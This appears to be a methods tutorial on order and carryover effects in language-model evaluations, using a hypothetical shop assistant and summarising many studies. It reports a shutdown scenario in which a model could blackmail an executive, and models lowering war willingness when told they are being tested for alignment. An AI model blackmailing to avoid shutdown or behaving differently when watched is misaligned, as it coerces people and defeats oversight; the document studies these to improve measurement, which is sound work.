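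This rules out copying as the whole explanation, but the error in this task was easy for the model to spot. If the task is to give an obscure city's latitude, nothing in the question contradicts the earlier answer, so copying could explain more of the carryover. Even on the easy task, the model kept the planted error about a quarter of the time.

They also considered whether the visible answer has more influence because it is in the context, while facts about real cities have to come from the model's weights. To test this, they made up 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The effect hardly changed. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

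In these experiments the model answers the same question twice. The shop researcher wants to know whether the answer to one question affects the answer to another, which is closer to Armstrong's experiment. The two versions of each conversation differed only in the planted "Yes" or "No", so the topic, the length and any hint of a test could not have caused the shift.

The shift often didn't look like consistency. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a "Yes" to one question made a "Yes" to the other more likely in only 19% of question pairs. Some of these results are reasonable, since someone who has just called chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. The direction of the shift could also depend on the system prompt. For one version of Qwen3 4B, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt asked it to answer as a helpful assistant instead of as a member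 of the public taking a survey.

Armstrong also found a pattern of internal activity in each model that the first answer produces whatever the topic. Canceling this pattern left at most 17% of the shift. In some models, canceling it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own, so the pattern seems to carry part of a general leaning toward yes or no. Some of what looks like commitment to a particular claim may just be that leaning. The shop researcher could check this by writing in different ratings on an unrelated topic. If a 7 for the importance of punctuality raised disclosure as much as a 7 for openness, commitment to openness would be a poor explanation.

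### Attributing the answer to someone else

If a model keeps an answer because the answer is its own, the same words should have less effect when they are attributed to another model. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that the first answer came from another model of similar size, it changed that answer in 33.2% of trials with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. Seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it.

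They conclude that the model is biased toward its own answers specifically. That is a natural reading, but the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt had not said about Gemma. A model might reasonably give less weight to an answer of unknown quality, whoever gave it. Adding the same remark to the prompt with the model's own answer would remove this difference.

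In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) ran a similar comparison on values. Eight models judged 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it's acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a seven-point scale. The researchers then picked a position the model had not favored and presented it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the position as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than its original favorite.

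| Model | Attributed to the model | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

These three models showed the largest effects. The other five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted the position in only 12% to 42% of trials when it was attributed to them, though this was still 5 to 27 points more often than when it came from another AI. A result about ownership from GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about newer models.

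The cue in the main experiment read "Note that your previous answer was X". To find out which words mattered, Wang and Koch tested it with and without "Note that" and with and without "your", using four models and 20 dilemmas. Pooled over the models, "your" made a clear difference and "Note that" did not, but the results varied considerably by model. GPT-4o adopted the position in 81% of trials with both, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself to cause the carryover, and the wording made little difference for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

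The 11% is useful for the shop researcher because it shows that mentioning a position without attributing it to anyone had little effect on GPT-4o, so the topic alone can't explain the 81%. However, the user made the claim about the earlier answer, and nothing in the model's own turn supported it. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to being told what they said, which may differ from how they respond to an answer they actually gave.

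In a separate call, Wang and Koch then repeated the planted position and argued for the model's original one. Most models that had adopted the planted position stuck with it 26% to 47% of the time. For GPT-4o, this rate hardly depended on who had supposedly held the position. Ownership may still matter after a challenge, however, because the groups are not comparable. The cases where GPT-4o adopted another AI's position are probably those where it was easiest to persuade.

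### Does the question look like a test?

Replacing or reattributing the answer leaves the question in place, so these arms can't show whether the model took the question for a test. One way to find out is to announce a test without asking the question. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) did this with 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors: chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times with and ten times without one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

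Over the 12,800 judgments, the sentence lowered average willingness by 13.43 points (95% interval 10.65 to 16.20), from 20.72 to 7.29. Willingness fell in all 20 models. The smallest drop was 5.41 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the largest was 26.77, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.83 to 0.06, which leaves almost nothing to analyze under the test condition.

The sentence also changed which fact had the most influence. This was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian victims for 12 of them with it. The change happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, the average change in the weight on civilian victims was too small to distinguish from zero. If a rating question had a similar effect on the shop assistant, it might raise disclosure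 a lot for some faults and hardly at all for others, so the researcher would need scenarios with both serious and trivial faults.

Chupilkin points out that the experiment doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. It also can't separate the effect of "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values". Mentioning human values might be enough to make a model more cautious, even without mentioning a test. It would help to add one version that announces a test of something irrelevant, such as arithmetic, and another that asks the model to consider human values without mentioning a test.

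A rating question is a much weaker hint of a test than an announcement. The shop researcher could keep the topic and vary the hint by having a curious customer ask for the rating in one arm and an evaluator ask for it in another. If disclosure rose by 16 points in both arms, suspicion of a test would be an unlikely cause.

### Does a model justify what it has done?

In the behavior-first arm, the model may adjust its stated values to fit its behavior. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1950s by persuading them to argue for something they don't believe. People often move toward the position they argued for, but the shift is smaller or absent if they don't think they chose to argue for it.

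Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 filler essays about the normal distribution. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales. Before the questions, the researchers told it that this was an unrelated task and that it should not base its answers on the previous one.

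The ratings followed the essays anyway. The average ratings of the two Putin groups were 3.8 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 3.8). The d is this large partly because the standard deviation measures only how much one model's answers vary between runs. The effect might also be an ordinary result of having a page of praise or criticism in the context.

The second study was meant to separate these explanations. It had 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. In the choice conditions, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and the other would help them more. In the no-choice conditions, they told it which kind to write. The gap between the pro- and anti-Putin groups was larger with a choice (d = 4.18) than without one (d = 3.23).

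Choice made ratings more positive after a favorable essay (d = 0.98) and more negative after a critical one (d = 0.25). The two effects look very unequal, but choice also raised the ratings slightly in the filler arm. Measured against the matching filler arm, the average ratings, in standardized units, shifted as follows:

| Essay | Shift without a choice | Shift with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
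| Anti-Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

So choice added nearly the same amount in both directions, and about three-quarters of the shift occurred without it. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's presence in the context may explain part of the result, but they argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, which they interpret as an analog of a human sense of self. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect.

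Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the explanation requires the model to treat its own writing differently from a user's. They repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some runs and the user's message supplying it in others. They did this in the chat interface, through the API, and with the whole exchange pasted into a single message. The ratings moved toward the essay's view in every case, whoever had written it.

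They also object to treating "context" as a rival explanation, because everything that affects a model's output in a conversation does so through the context. This seems right, and it applies equally to topics, commitments and hints of a test. The experiments can still establish which features of the text matter.

The three repetitions are good evidence that an essay can shift a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. The effect of choice remains open because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study. They argue that small changes in wording often have odd effects on models, which is a general reason for doubt, but they did not test this wording. Although ratings shifted in both authorship conditions, the model's own essay could still have a larger effect than a supplied one.

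In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) present new data that they say invalidate this evidence. They also restate the finding about choice and reject the charge that they treated the model as human, since they wrote in their original paper that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that the results don't indicate sentience.

Other evidence suggests that authorship matters at least sometimes. In Wang and Koch's experiment, GPT-4o was far more likely to adopt a moral position when it was presented as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also rate their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs attributed to other models. One possible explanation for the difference is that an essay's arguments could change the ratings whoever wrote them, while a bare number has little influence unless the model gave it. Nobody in this dispute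 has tested that explanation directly.

### Which arms would settle the dispute?

A forked design could test the effects of authorship and choice together. The experimenter would collect pro- and anti-Putin essays and use the same texts in every arm, which removes differences in essay quality between arms without relying on another model to judge it. She would vary the request before the essay (a free choice or an order) and the essay's author. In half of the arms, the essay would be in the model's own turn. In the other half, a user would present both the request and the essay as part of someone else's conversation.

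The result to compare is the gap between the ratings after the pro- and anti-Putin essays. In Lehr and colleagues' second study, this gap was about 2.3 standardized units with a choice and 1.8 without. The competing explanations predict roughly these patterns:

| What moves the ratings | Own essay, choice | Own essay, order | Another's essay, choice | Another's essay, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
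| Only the essay's text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The text and the wording of the request | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| The text, plus choice if the essay is the model's own | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

She should add a masked arm for each kind of request, with "xx" in place of the essay. In the choice wording, the user tells the model that a positive essay, for example, would be more helpful. The model might infer from this what the user wants to hear and rate Putin more highly, even without an essay.

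The last pattern in the table would best support Lehr and colleagues. It would show that GPT-4o gives extra weight to text it appears to have written by choice. It would not show why, since the model could have learned to do this from human writing in which people defend their choices. The experimenter should also test several topics and newer models, because both original studies used one model and one politician.

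The shop researcher can adapt this to find out why the assistant's average rating fell from 6.1 to 5.6 after the kettle conversation. She would show the model each conversation from the behavior-first arm as another assistant's transcript, then ask for the rating. If the average still fell to 5.6, reading about a customer and a faulty kettle would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed at 6.1, the drop would depend on the model having handled the customer itself. She could then replace its replies with ones that disclose the fault and see whether the rating goes back up.

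## What is learned by branching on every possible first answer?

In the elicitation-first arm, the model chooses its own first answer, so few conversations begin with a rare one. If the shop assistant answers "no" to a question in 1% of runs, only about ten of the researcher's 1,000 runs will continue from a "no". She can instead create a forced branch by writing the "no" into the context herself. If she does this for every possible first answer and knows how probable each one was, she can work out how often every combination of first and second answers would occur.

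### From two questions to a joint distribution

Kang used forced branches to study question order in models that answer with a single token. For questions A and B, the procedure is:

1. Ask A and read the probability of each permitted answer from the model.
2. Fork the conversation, and write a different answer into each branch as the model's own turn.
3. Ask B in every branch and read the probabilities again.
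4. Multiply the probabilities in each branch by the probability of the first answer written there.
5. Repeat everything with B first.

In symbols, the probability of answering a and then b is

p_AB(a, b) = p_A(a) × p(b | A was answered a).

Suppose A asks the assistant whether it tells customers about known faults, and B is a customer asking whether the kettle has one. Asked alone, A gets a "yes" with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.62. With A first, the researcher reads these values:

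| Answer written for A | Its probability | "Yes" to B in this branch | Joint probability with "yes" to B | Joint probability with "no" to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The assistant admits the fault with probability 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, which is 16 percentage points higher than when the customer's question is asked alone. The increase comes from the branch where the answer to A is "yes", which puts the probability 18 points above the isolated value, while a "no" puts it 2 points below.

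Suppose that in the other order the assistant says "yes" to A with probability 0.95 after admitting the fault and 0.70 after denying it. Its overall probability of "yes" to A is then 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.855, down from 0.90. The calculation needs six readings, three per order, and has no sampling noise. If the second measurement is a full reply to a customer, she has to sample replies in each branch, but she can weight the disclosure rates the same way.

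Multiplying the separate probabilities would take only two readings, but it assumes that the first answer doesn't affect the second, which is what she wants to test. The product for two "yes" answers is 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.56, compared with 0.72 in the table. It is also the same whichever question comes first, so it could never show an order effect. Using the shifted value for B gives 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.70, which keeps the average carryover but loses the difference between the "yes" and "no" branches.

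### The Clinton and Gore poll

With the joint distributions for both orders, a researcher can test for patterns that the averages don't show. Kang tested for one found in surveys of people. In the 1997 Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, Clinton's honesty rating was 7 points higher when he came second, and Gore's was 8 points lower when he did. Yet the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

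The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", states that this share is the same in both orders. Written as a difference,

q = [p_AB(yes, no) + p_AB(no, yes)] − [p_BA(yes, no) + p_BA(no, yes)],

and the equality holds if q = 0. In the shop example, the answers disagree with probability 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24 when A comes first. With the customer first, the figure is 0.62 × 0.05 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.297, so q is about −0.06 and the equality fails.

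Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which a first measurement changes the state that the second one acts on. According to Kang, they and their colleagues later found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, mostly national surveys. This fit is impressive because the model has no parameter that could be tuned to make q zero.

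However, a similar poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson violates the equality. The usual explanation is that respondents received background information before each question. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the information could be counted as part of the question, in which case the equality should hold. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) adds that the simplest quantum models also imply other equalities, and that both polls strongly violate at least one of them, even though the Clinton and Gore data satisfy the first equality.

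### Repetition also satisfies the equality

Kang proves that a much simpler process gives q = 0. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as they would have if it had come first. Let u and v be the probabilities of "yes" to A and B when each comes first. The answers can disagree only if the person does not repeat, so with A first the probability of disagreement is

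(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v].

Putting B first swaps u and v, which leaves the expression unchanged. The equality therefore holds for any r, even though the second answers shift toward the first.

Repetition comes close to the Gallup percentages. With u = 0.50 for Clinton, v = 0.68 for Gore and r = 0.42, it predicts 57.6% for Clinton and 60.4% for Gore when they come second, and the poll found 57% and 60%. But it also predicts that 29% of respondents would give different answers to the two questions, and only about 22% did. It does poorly across other surveys as well. It implies larger order effects when the two questions get very different answers, but Kang cites a correlation of only 0.04 between the predicted and actual effects.

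Repetition therefore explains people's answers poorly, but it shows that satisfying the equality doesn't identify the process behind a set of answers. A violation doesn't identify the process either, since q will usually differ from zero if, for example, a model repeats itself more often after A than after B.

### A pilot on one small model

Kang tried the procedure with 18 question pairs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters. Ten pairs came from past surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed (one asked about Tony Blair and Gordon Brown), and five were new. Kang counted the equality as satisfied if q was within 0.02 of zero. Five pairs satisfied it and 13 did not.

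These verdicts mean little because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, which Kang defined as one answer having a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. When every answer is nearly certain, the chance of disagreement in each order is close to 0 or 1, so the equality either holds almost exactly or fails almost completely. There are then no intermediate probabilities from which to learn how the first answer affects the second.

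Kang also told the model to answer as an average American survey respondent would have in a particular year. Seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated, but the instruction changed the answers, sometimes drastically. For one pair, q went from −0.01 to −1.00. A q of −1.00 means the answers always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

The answer labels also mattered. In the 13 pairs from the first two groups, the model answered A or B, and Kang ran each pair with the letters assigned both ways. Swapping the letters changed the verdict in 4 of the 13 pairs. For the Clinton and Gore questions, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 doesn't describe the model's behavior under either.

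One survey pair, labeled s1-07, had a large order effect and still satisfied the equality. Averaged over the two letter assignments, its results were:

| Order | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.387 | 0 | 0 | 0.613 |
| B first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Asking A first raised the probability of "yes" to both questions by 39 percentage points compared with asking B first. But the two answers never disagreed in either order, so q was zero. A model that always repeats its first answer would produce this table, and so would a model that applies one standard to both sides. The second explanation is plausible here because Kang classes the pair as a question about reciprocity. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the letter assignment. Based on Kang's figures, the probability of two "yes" answers with A first was about 68% under one assignment and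 9% under the other.

The pilot tested one small model with one-token answers, and Kang doesn't claim that other models behave the same way. The saturation could come from training that rewards decisive answers, the forced choice between two letters, or strong preferences on these particular questions, but the pilot can't separate these causes.

A researcher should check for saturation before interpreting anything else. The shop researcher can do this by reading the isolated probabilities first. If the assistant admits the kettle's fault with probability 0.999, she should look for a less clear-cut fault, because resampling would return the same answer nearly every time. Kang suggests combining several personas or models, which gives real variation between respondents. The researcher should then report the results for each separately, because a positive q in one and a negative q in another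 can cancel.

### What if the model would never say that?

A forced branch may contain an answer the model would almost never give. This has little effect on an average that weights each branch by its probability. If "no" has a probability of 0.01, an error of 30 percentage points in the disclosure rate after "no" changes the overall rate by only 0.3 points. The problem is much more serious if the researcher reports that branch by itself, for example as evidence of how the assistant acts when it doesn't value openness.

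Kang's setup also avoids part of the problem. With reasoning turned off and one-token answers, a "no" written by the experimenter leaves exactly the same context as a "no" sampled from the model, so the next answer has the same distribution in both cases, even if the model rarely answers "no". With paragraph-length answers, the experimenter's text will rarely match what the model would have written.

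Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of text in reasoning. Their models played a company's email assistant that was about to be shut down and had learned of an executive's affair, so it could blackmail him or expose him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing things like doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different run of the same model. For the resampled version, they drew new sentences from the model at that exact point and kept those with the intended meaning. They also ran the comparison on math problems. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had no effect on the text immediately after them:

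| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |

In the two email scenarios, the model ignored edited sentences about two to four times as often as resampled ones. The edits had little effect on the final decision, while some resampled insertions eliminated blackmail. A researcher who used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that doubts hardly affect the decision.

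The math results show the opposite, so resampled text doesn't always have more effect. The resampled sentences also fit their context better. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responded to the specific idea before it. This better fit may explain some of the advantage of resampling, and a careful writer could partly imitate it.

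### Fabricated answers that go against a preference

Later work is closer to a forced branch. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between everyday options, such as indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, so it would rarely give the opposite answer. In one version of the experiment, they wrote the opposite answer into the conversation as the model's earlier turn, with a few sentences of reasons, and had the user ask for a final choice.

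Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in roughly a third of these cases. When asked afterwards, it identified the fabricated turn as inserted only about 9% of the time, and it never said this about a turn it had written. So in most of the cases where it went back, it still described the fabricated turn as its own.

All eight models in the main experiment resisted fabricated answers much more often when the answers opposed their preferences than when the answers matched them. Having another model reword the text made the three Claude models far more likely to notice the insertion, but it had almost no effect on whether they returned to their preferred answer. The content of the answer therefore seems to affect later behavior more than whether the text sounds like the model. The experiment can't show whether a model would also return to its preferred answer after giving the rare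 one on its own, because the researchers had removed the questions where models give the rare answer often enough to measure this.

The models seldom mentioned the insertions without being asked. In a separate test with 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so when a user just told them to continue. So even if a transcript contains no complaint about a forced history, an experimenter can't assume the history was convincing.

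Forced text can also change how variable the next output is. One measure of this is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that, for models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from elsewhere.

In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". Entropy in the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened with all eight topics tested. The version of the model without assistant training showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the higher entropy was not simply due to the broader request allowing more varied replies. Forcing an answer the model was not about to write could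 therefore make its later answers look less saturated than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

An inserted history can also make carryover look smaller than it is. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models were most lenient toward their own actions when they had just generated them, and much less lenient when the researchers supplied them.

### Choosing between forced and sampled histories

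Forcing each possible first answer works best when the answers are few and short, the model doesn't reason before giving them, and each has a reasonable chance of occurring. A seven-point rating qualifies, with one branch per rating. The researcher should report each branch's probability next to its result, so that readers can tell ordinary conversations from rare ones.

Forcing an answer also helps separate its effect from that of the reasoning behind it. If the assistant reasons before it rates openness, conversations with a 7 and conversations with a 5 will contain different reasoning, and either the number or the reasoning could change what it tells the customer. Keeping the reasoning fixed and changing only the number isolates the number's effect, though a 5 after an argument for a 7 may read like a mistake.

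She should keep to sampled histories when the first measurement is a long reply or a series of actions with tools, or when she wants to know what will happen in real use. In the behavior-first arm, for example, the kettle question has too many possible replies to list, so she can let the assistant reply freely and then group the conversations by whether it disclosed the fault.

If she needs more examples of a rare reply, she can resample until the model produces one and continue from there. A reply with 10% probability takes ten attempts on average, and one with 1% probability takes a hundred. If that would take too many attempts for the whole experiment, she can collect a few sampled histories and compare them with forced ones that contain the same answer. If the assistant discloses the fault in 67% of runs where it produced the rating of 5 itself, but in 80% of runs where the 5 was written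 in for it, the forced branch is a poor substitute for the sampled one.

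## When does averaging over the two orders mislead?

Suppose the shop wants a single number for how far the assistant's behavior falls short of its stated values. Calculating this gap in each order and averaging the two results removes the effect of order only if the two measurements change each other by the same amount in the same direction, which they don't in the kettle example.

### What the average contains

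To subtract a disclosure rate from a rating, she first has to put both on one scale. Disclosure is already a percentage, so she could rescale the seven-point ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100. The isolated mean rating of 6.1 becomes 85, and the mean of 5.6 after the kettle conversation becomes 76.7.

Let E₀ and B₀ be the clean values, which are the mean rating and the disclosure rate when nothing has been measured beforehand. C_B and C_E are still the carryovers into the behavior and the rating, now both in points on the 0–100 scale. Only the second measurement in each order contains carryover, so the gaps are

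elicitation-first: E₀ − (B₀ + C_B) = E₀ − B₀ − C_B

behavior-first: (E₀ + C_E) − B₀ = E₀ − B₀ + C_E

average: E₀ − B₀ + (C_E − C_B)/2.

The last term is the bias, and it is zero only if C_E = C_B. In the shop, C_B is +16 and C_E is −8.3:

| Arm | Rating | Disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| Elicitation-first | 85 | 78 | 7 |
| Behavior-first | 76.7 | 62 | 14.7 |
| Average of the two orders | | | 10.8 |

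The average is less than half the clean gap, and more runs would only make it a more precise estimate of 10.8. She can recover the clean gap from the ordered arms by taking only the first measurement from each, which gives 85 − 62 = 23, provided that nothing about the second task leaked into the first.

Averaging works when coming second shifts both measurements by the same amount. If each carryover were +10, the two orders would give gaps of 13 and 33, which average to 23, the gap without carryover.

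Averaging fails when the model's second response shifts to be more consistent with its first. Disclosure then rises toward the high rating when the rating comes first, and the rating falls toward the lower disclosure rate when disclosure comes first. The carryovers have opposite signs, so both gaps shrink. Suppose each second measurement moves halfway toward the first. Both orders then give a gap of 11.5, and so does their average, but the clean gap is twice as large. The researcher would see no difference between the orders and might conclude that order doesn't matter. Agreement between the orders is not evidence that the average is right, because the gaps in the two orders differ by C_E + C_B, whereas the bias depends on C_E − C_B.

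### The common scale is an assumption

A rating of 85 out of 100 isn't a prediction that the assistant will disclose the fault in 85% of conversations. If the researcher had divided the ratings by 7 instead, the clean gap would be 25.1 and the average 13.6.

Whether the carryovers are equal also depends on the scale. Suppose the rating question raised disclosure by 16.7 percentage points and the kettle conversation raised the rating by one point. The carryovers would be equal on the first scale, but on the second the one-point rise would count as only 14.3. She can avoid this problem by reporting C_B and C_E each in its own units.

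If the size of the gap matters, she could instead ask the assistant in how many of 100 such conversations it would mention the fault. Blandfort and Pawar also asked models for predicted rates. Both measurements would then be percentages of the same thing, so the gap would be the error in the assistant's prediction.

### The same condition in experiments on people

Psychologists and doctors have known about this problem for decades. In *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976), Greenwald considered an experiment that gives several drugs to the same people. He called counterbalancing only a partial solution, because one drug may interfere with another but not vice versa. According to *Asymmetrical Transfer* (1983), such interference can make a drug's effect look smaller or larger than it is.

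*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, August 2026), a Peking University working paper, gives the exact condition under which averaging misleads in experiments with two rounds. Each person receives a treatment and a control in random order, and researchers measure the same outcome after each. In the paper's main example, respondents rate their support for government spending on "welfare" in one round and on "assistance to the poor" in the other.

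Let τ be the average effect of the treatment, and let δ be the carryover gap, the average carryover when the control comes first minus the average carryover when the treatment comes first. The difference between treatment and control is τ in the first round and τ + δ in the second, so pooling the rounds gives τ + δ/2. This matches the shop formula if the rating is the treatment and the behavior is the control, with δ = C_E − C_B = −24.3.

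Pooling is therefore unbiased exactly when δ = 0, that is, when the average carryover is the same in both orders. Carryover can still be large and vary from person to person.

The bias can also go the other way. According to *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023), the usual average understates or overstates a treatment's effect depending on the sign of the combined carryover. In the shop, if the rating question lowered disclosure by 10 points and the kettle conversation raised the rating by 5, the average gap would be 30.5 instead of 23.

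### Can a test justify averaging?

A researcher might test whether the first-round and second-round differences are the same, and pool the rounds if they don't differ significantly. Liu and Zhang advise against this for two reasons.

The test often fails to detect a carryover gap that matters. The welfare experiment had 453 respondents, who answered on a three-point scale. With that sample, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a carryover gap of 0.34 points, while the first round alone gives an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points. When Liu and Zhang created a carryover gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers in one order, the test did not detect it.

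Using a test to choose the estimate also makes the reported confidence interval unreliable. In calculations based on the same experiment, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when there was no carryover gap, and 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points.

The shop researcher would have the same trouble. With 100 conversations in each order, she would probably detect the gap of −24.3 points. But she would miss a gap of 10 points about 70% of the time, and then report an average that was off by 5 points.

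Liu and Zhang recommend giving reasons why the average carryovers should be nearly equal, and reporting how unequal they would have to be to overturn the result. At the 5% level, the smallest carryover gap that would make a significant pooled estimate nonsignificant is

2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × the pooled estimate,

where t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. For the shop, the pooled estimate is 10.8 and its standard error is about 3.3, so the threshold is a carryover gap of about +9 points. The actual gap has the opposite sign, so the assistant still falls short of its stated value. This calculation protects only the direction of the result, and the size remains wrong by more than half.

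Liu and Zhang found that in eight papers with significant pooled results, the estimated carryover gap averaged 35% of the pooled effect. Overturning the results would have required a gap averaging 117% of the effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six classic political science experiments with 13,163 US adults. According to Liu and Zhang, a later version of that study found that repeated measurement shrank effects by about 20%.

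These figures are fairly reassuring about surveys, but they are weak evidence that gaps are small in language models. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, a questionnaire about independent judgment almost stopped models from giving in to the user.

### How much precision does averaging add?

Survey researchers accept the risk of bias because pooling can make an estimate much more precise. In the welfare experiment, pooling reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. Someone who generally favors public spending will tend to give high answers in both rounds, and subtracting one answer from the other removes that tendency.

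The shop researcher gains much less, because every run starts from the same prefix and there are no differences between people to remove. With 100 conversations in each order, she takes 400 measurements, and the average gap has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If she instead took 200 isolated ratings and 200 isolated replies, the clean gap would have a slightly larger standard error, about 3.6 points, but it would not have the average's 12-point bias.

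If she has only the two ordered arms, she should still use the first measurements. Jiang and Ding (2025) prove in *Principled analysis of crossover designs* that, with two orders and no assumptions about carryover, the only weighted sum of the group averages that gives an unbiased estimate of the first-round effect is the difference between the first measurements.

### When a fixed letter looks like indifference

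Averaging can also mislead when researchers vary the order of the answer options. Many tests of values ask a model to choose between options labeled A and B, and models often favor one letter or position. The standard remedy is to swap the options in half of the runs and average the results. *GYROval* (2026) describes this as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return nothing but text.

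*BayesBench* (2026) proves that rotating the options through every position cancels the bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. The proof doesn't cover a model that ignores the options and always gives the same letter. Suppose two models have to choose between honesty and kindness:

| Model | Chooses honesty when it is option A | Chooses honesty when it is option B | Average |
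|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "B" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The averages are identical, but the second model's answers contain no information about its values. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call this a position lock. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as consistency against mercy, and collected 40 one-letter answers to each, with the labels swapped in half of them. They then calculated how strongly each model favored one side:

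concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of answers that chose a particular side. A score of 1 means that the model always chose the same side of each dilemma, and 0 means that it split evenly on all of them. They counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same with both labelings. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Concentration | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
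|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" 95% of the time, but its concentration scores alone would suggest that it had almost no preferences. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with each labeling, so each option averaged exactly 50% across the two labelings. On the seven dilemmas where its letter changed when the labels were swapped, its concentration was 0.62.

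Across the nine models, concentration and the share of locked dilemmas had a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues consider this almost automatic, because a locked dilemma averages close to 50%, which lowers concentration. Their better evidence comes from running the same models with different settings. When they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash room to reason, its concentration rose from 0.06 to 0.63 and its locked dilemmas fell from 18 to 4. Claude Opus 4.8's concentration rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when they switched from Anthropic's command-line program to the plain API, with reasoning off in both. They claim only that the low scores can't be read as indifference, not that the higher scores are the models' true values.

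Chance alone will make some dilemmas look locked. A model with no preference would have the same most common letter in both sets of 20 runs in about 34% of dilemmas, or about 6 of 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 are clearly above that, but Claude Sonnet 5's 9 could be due to chance.

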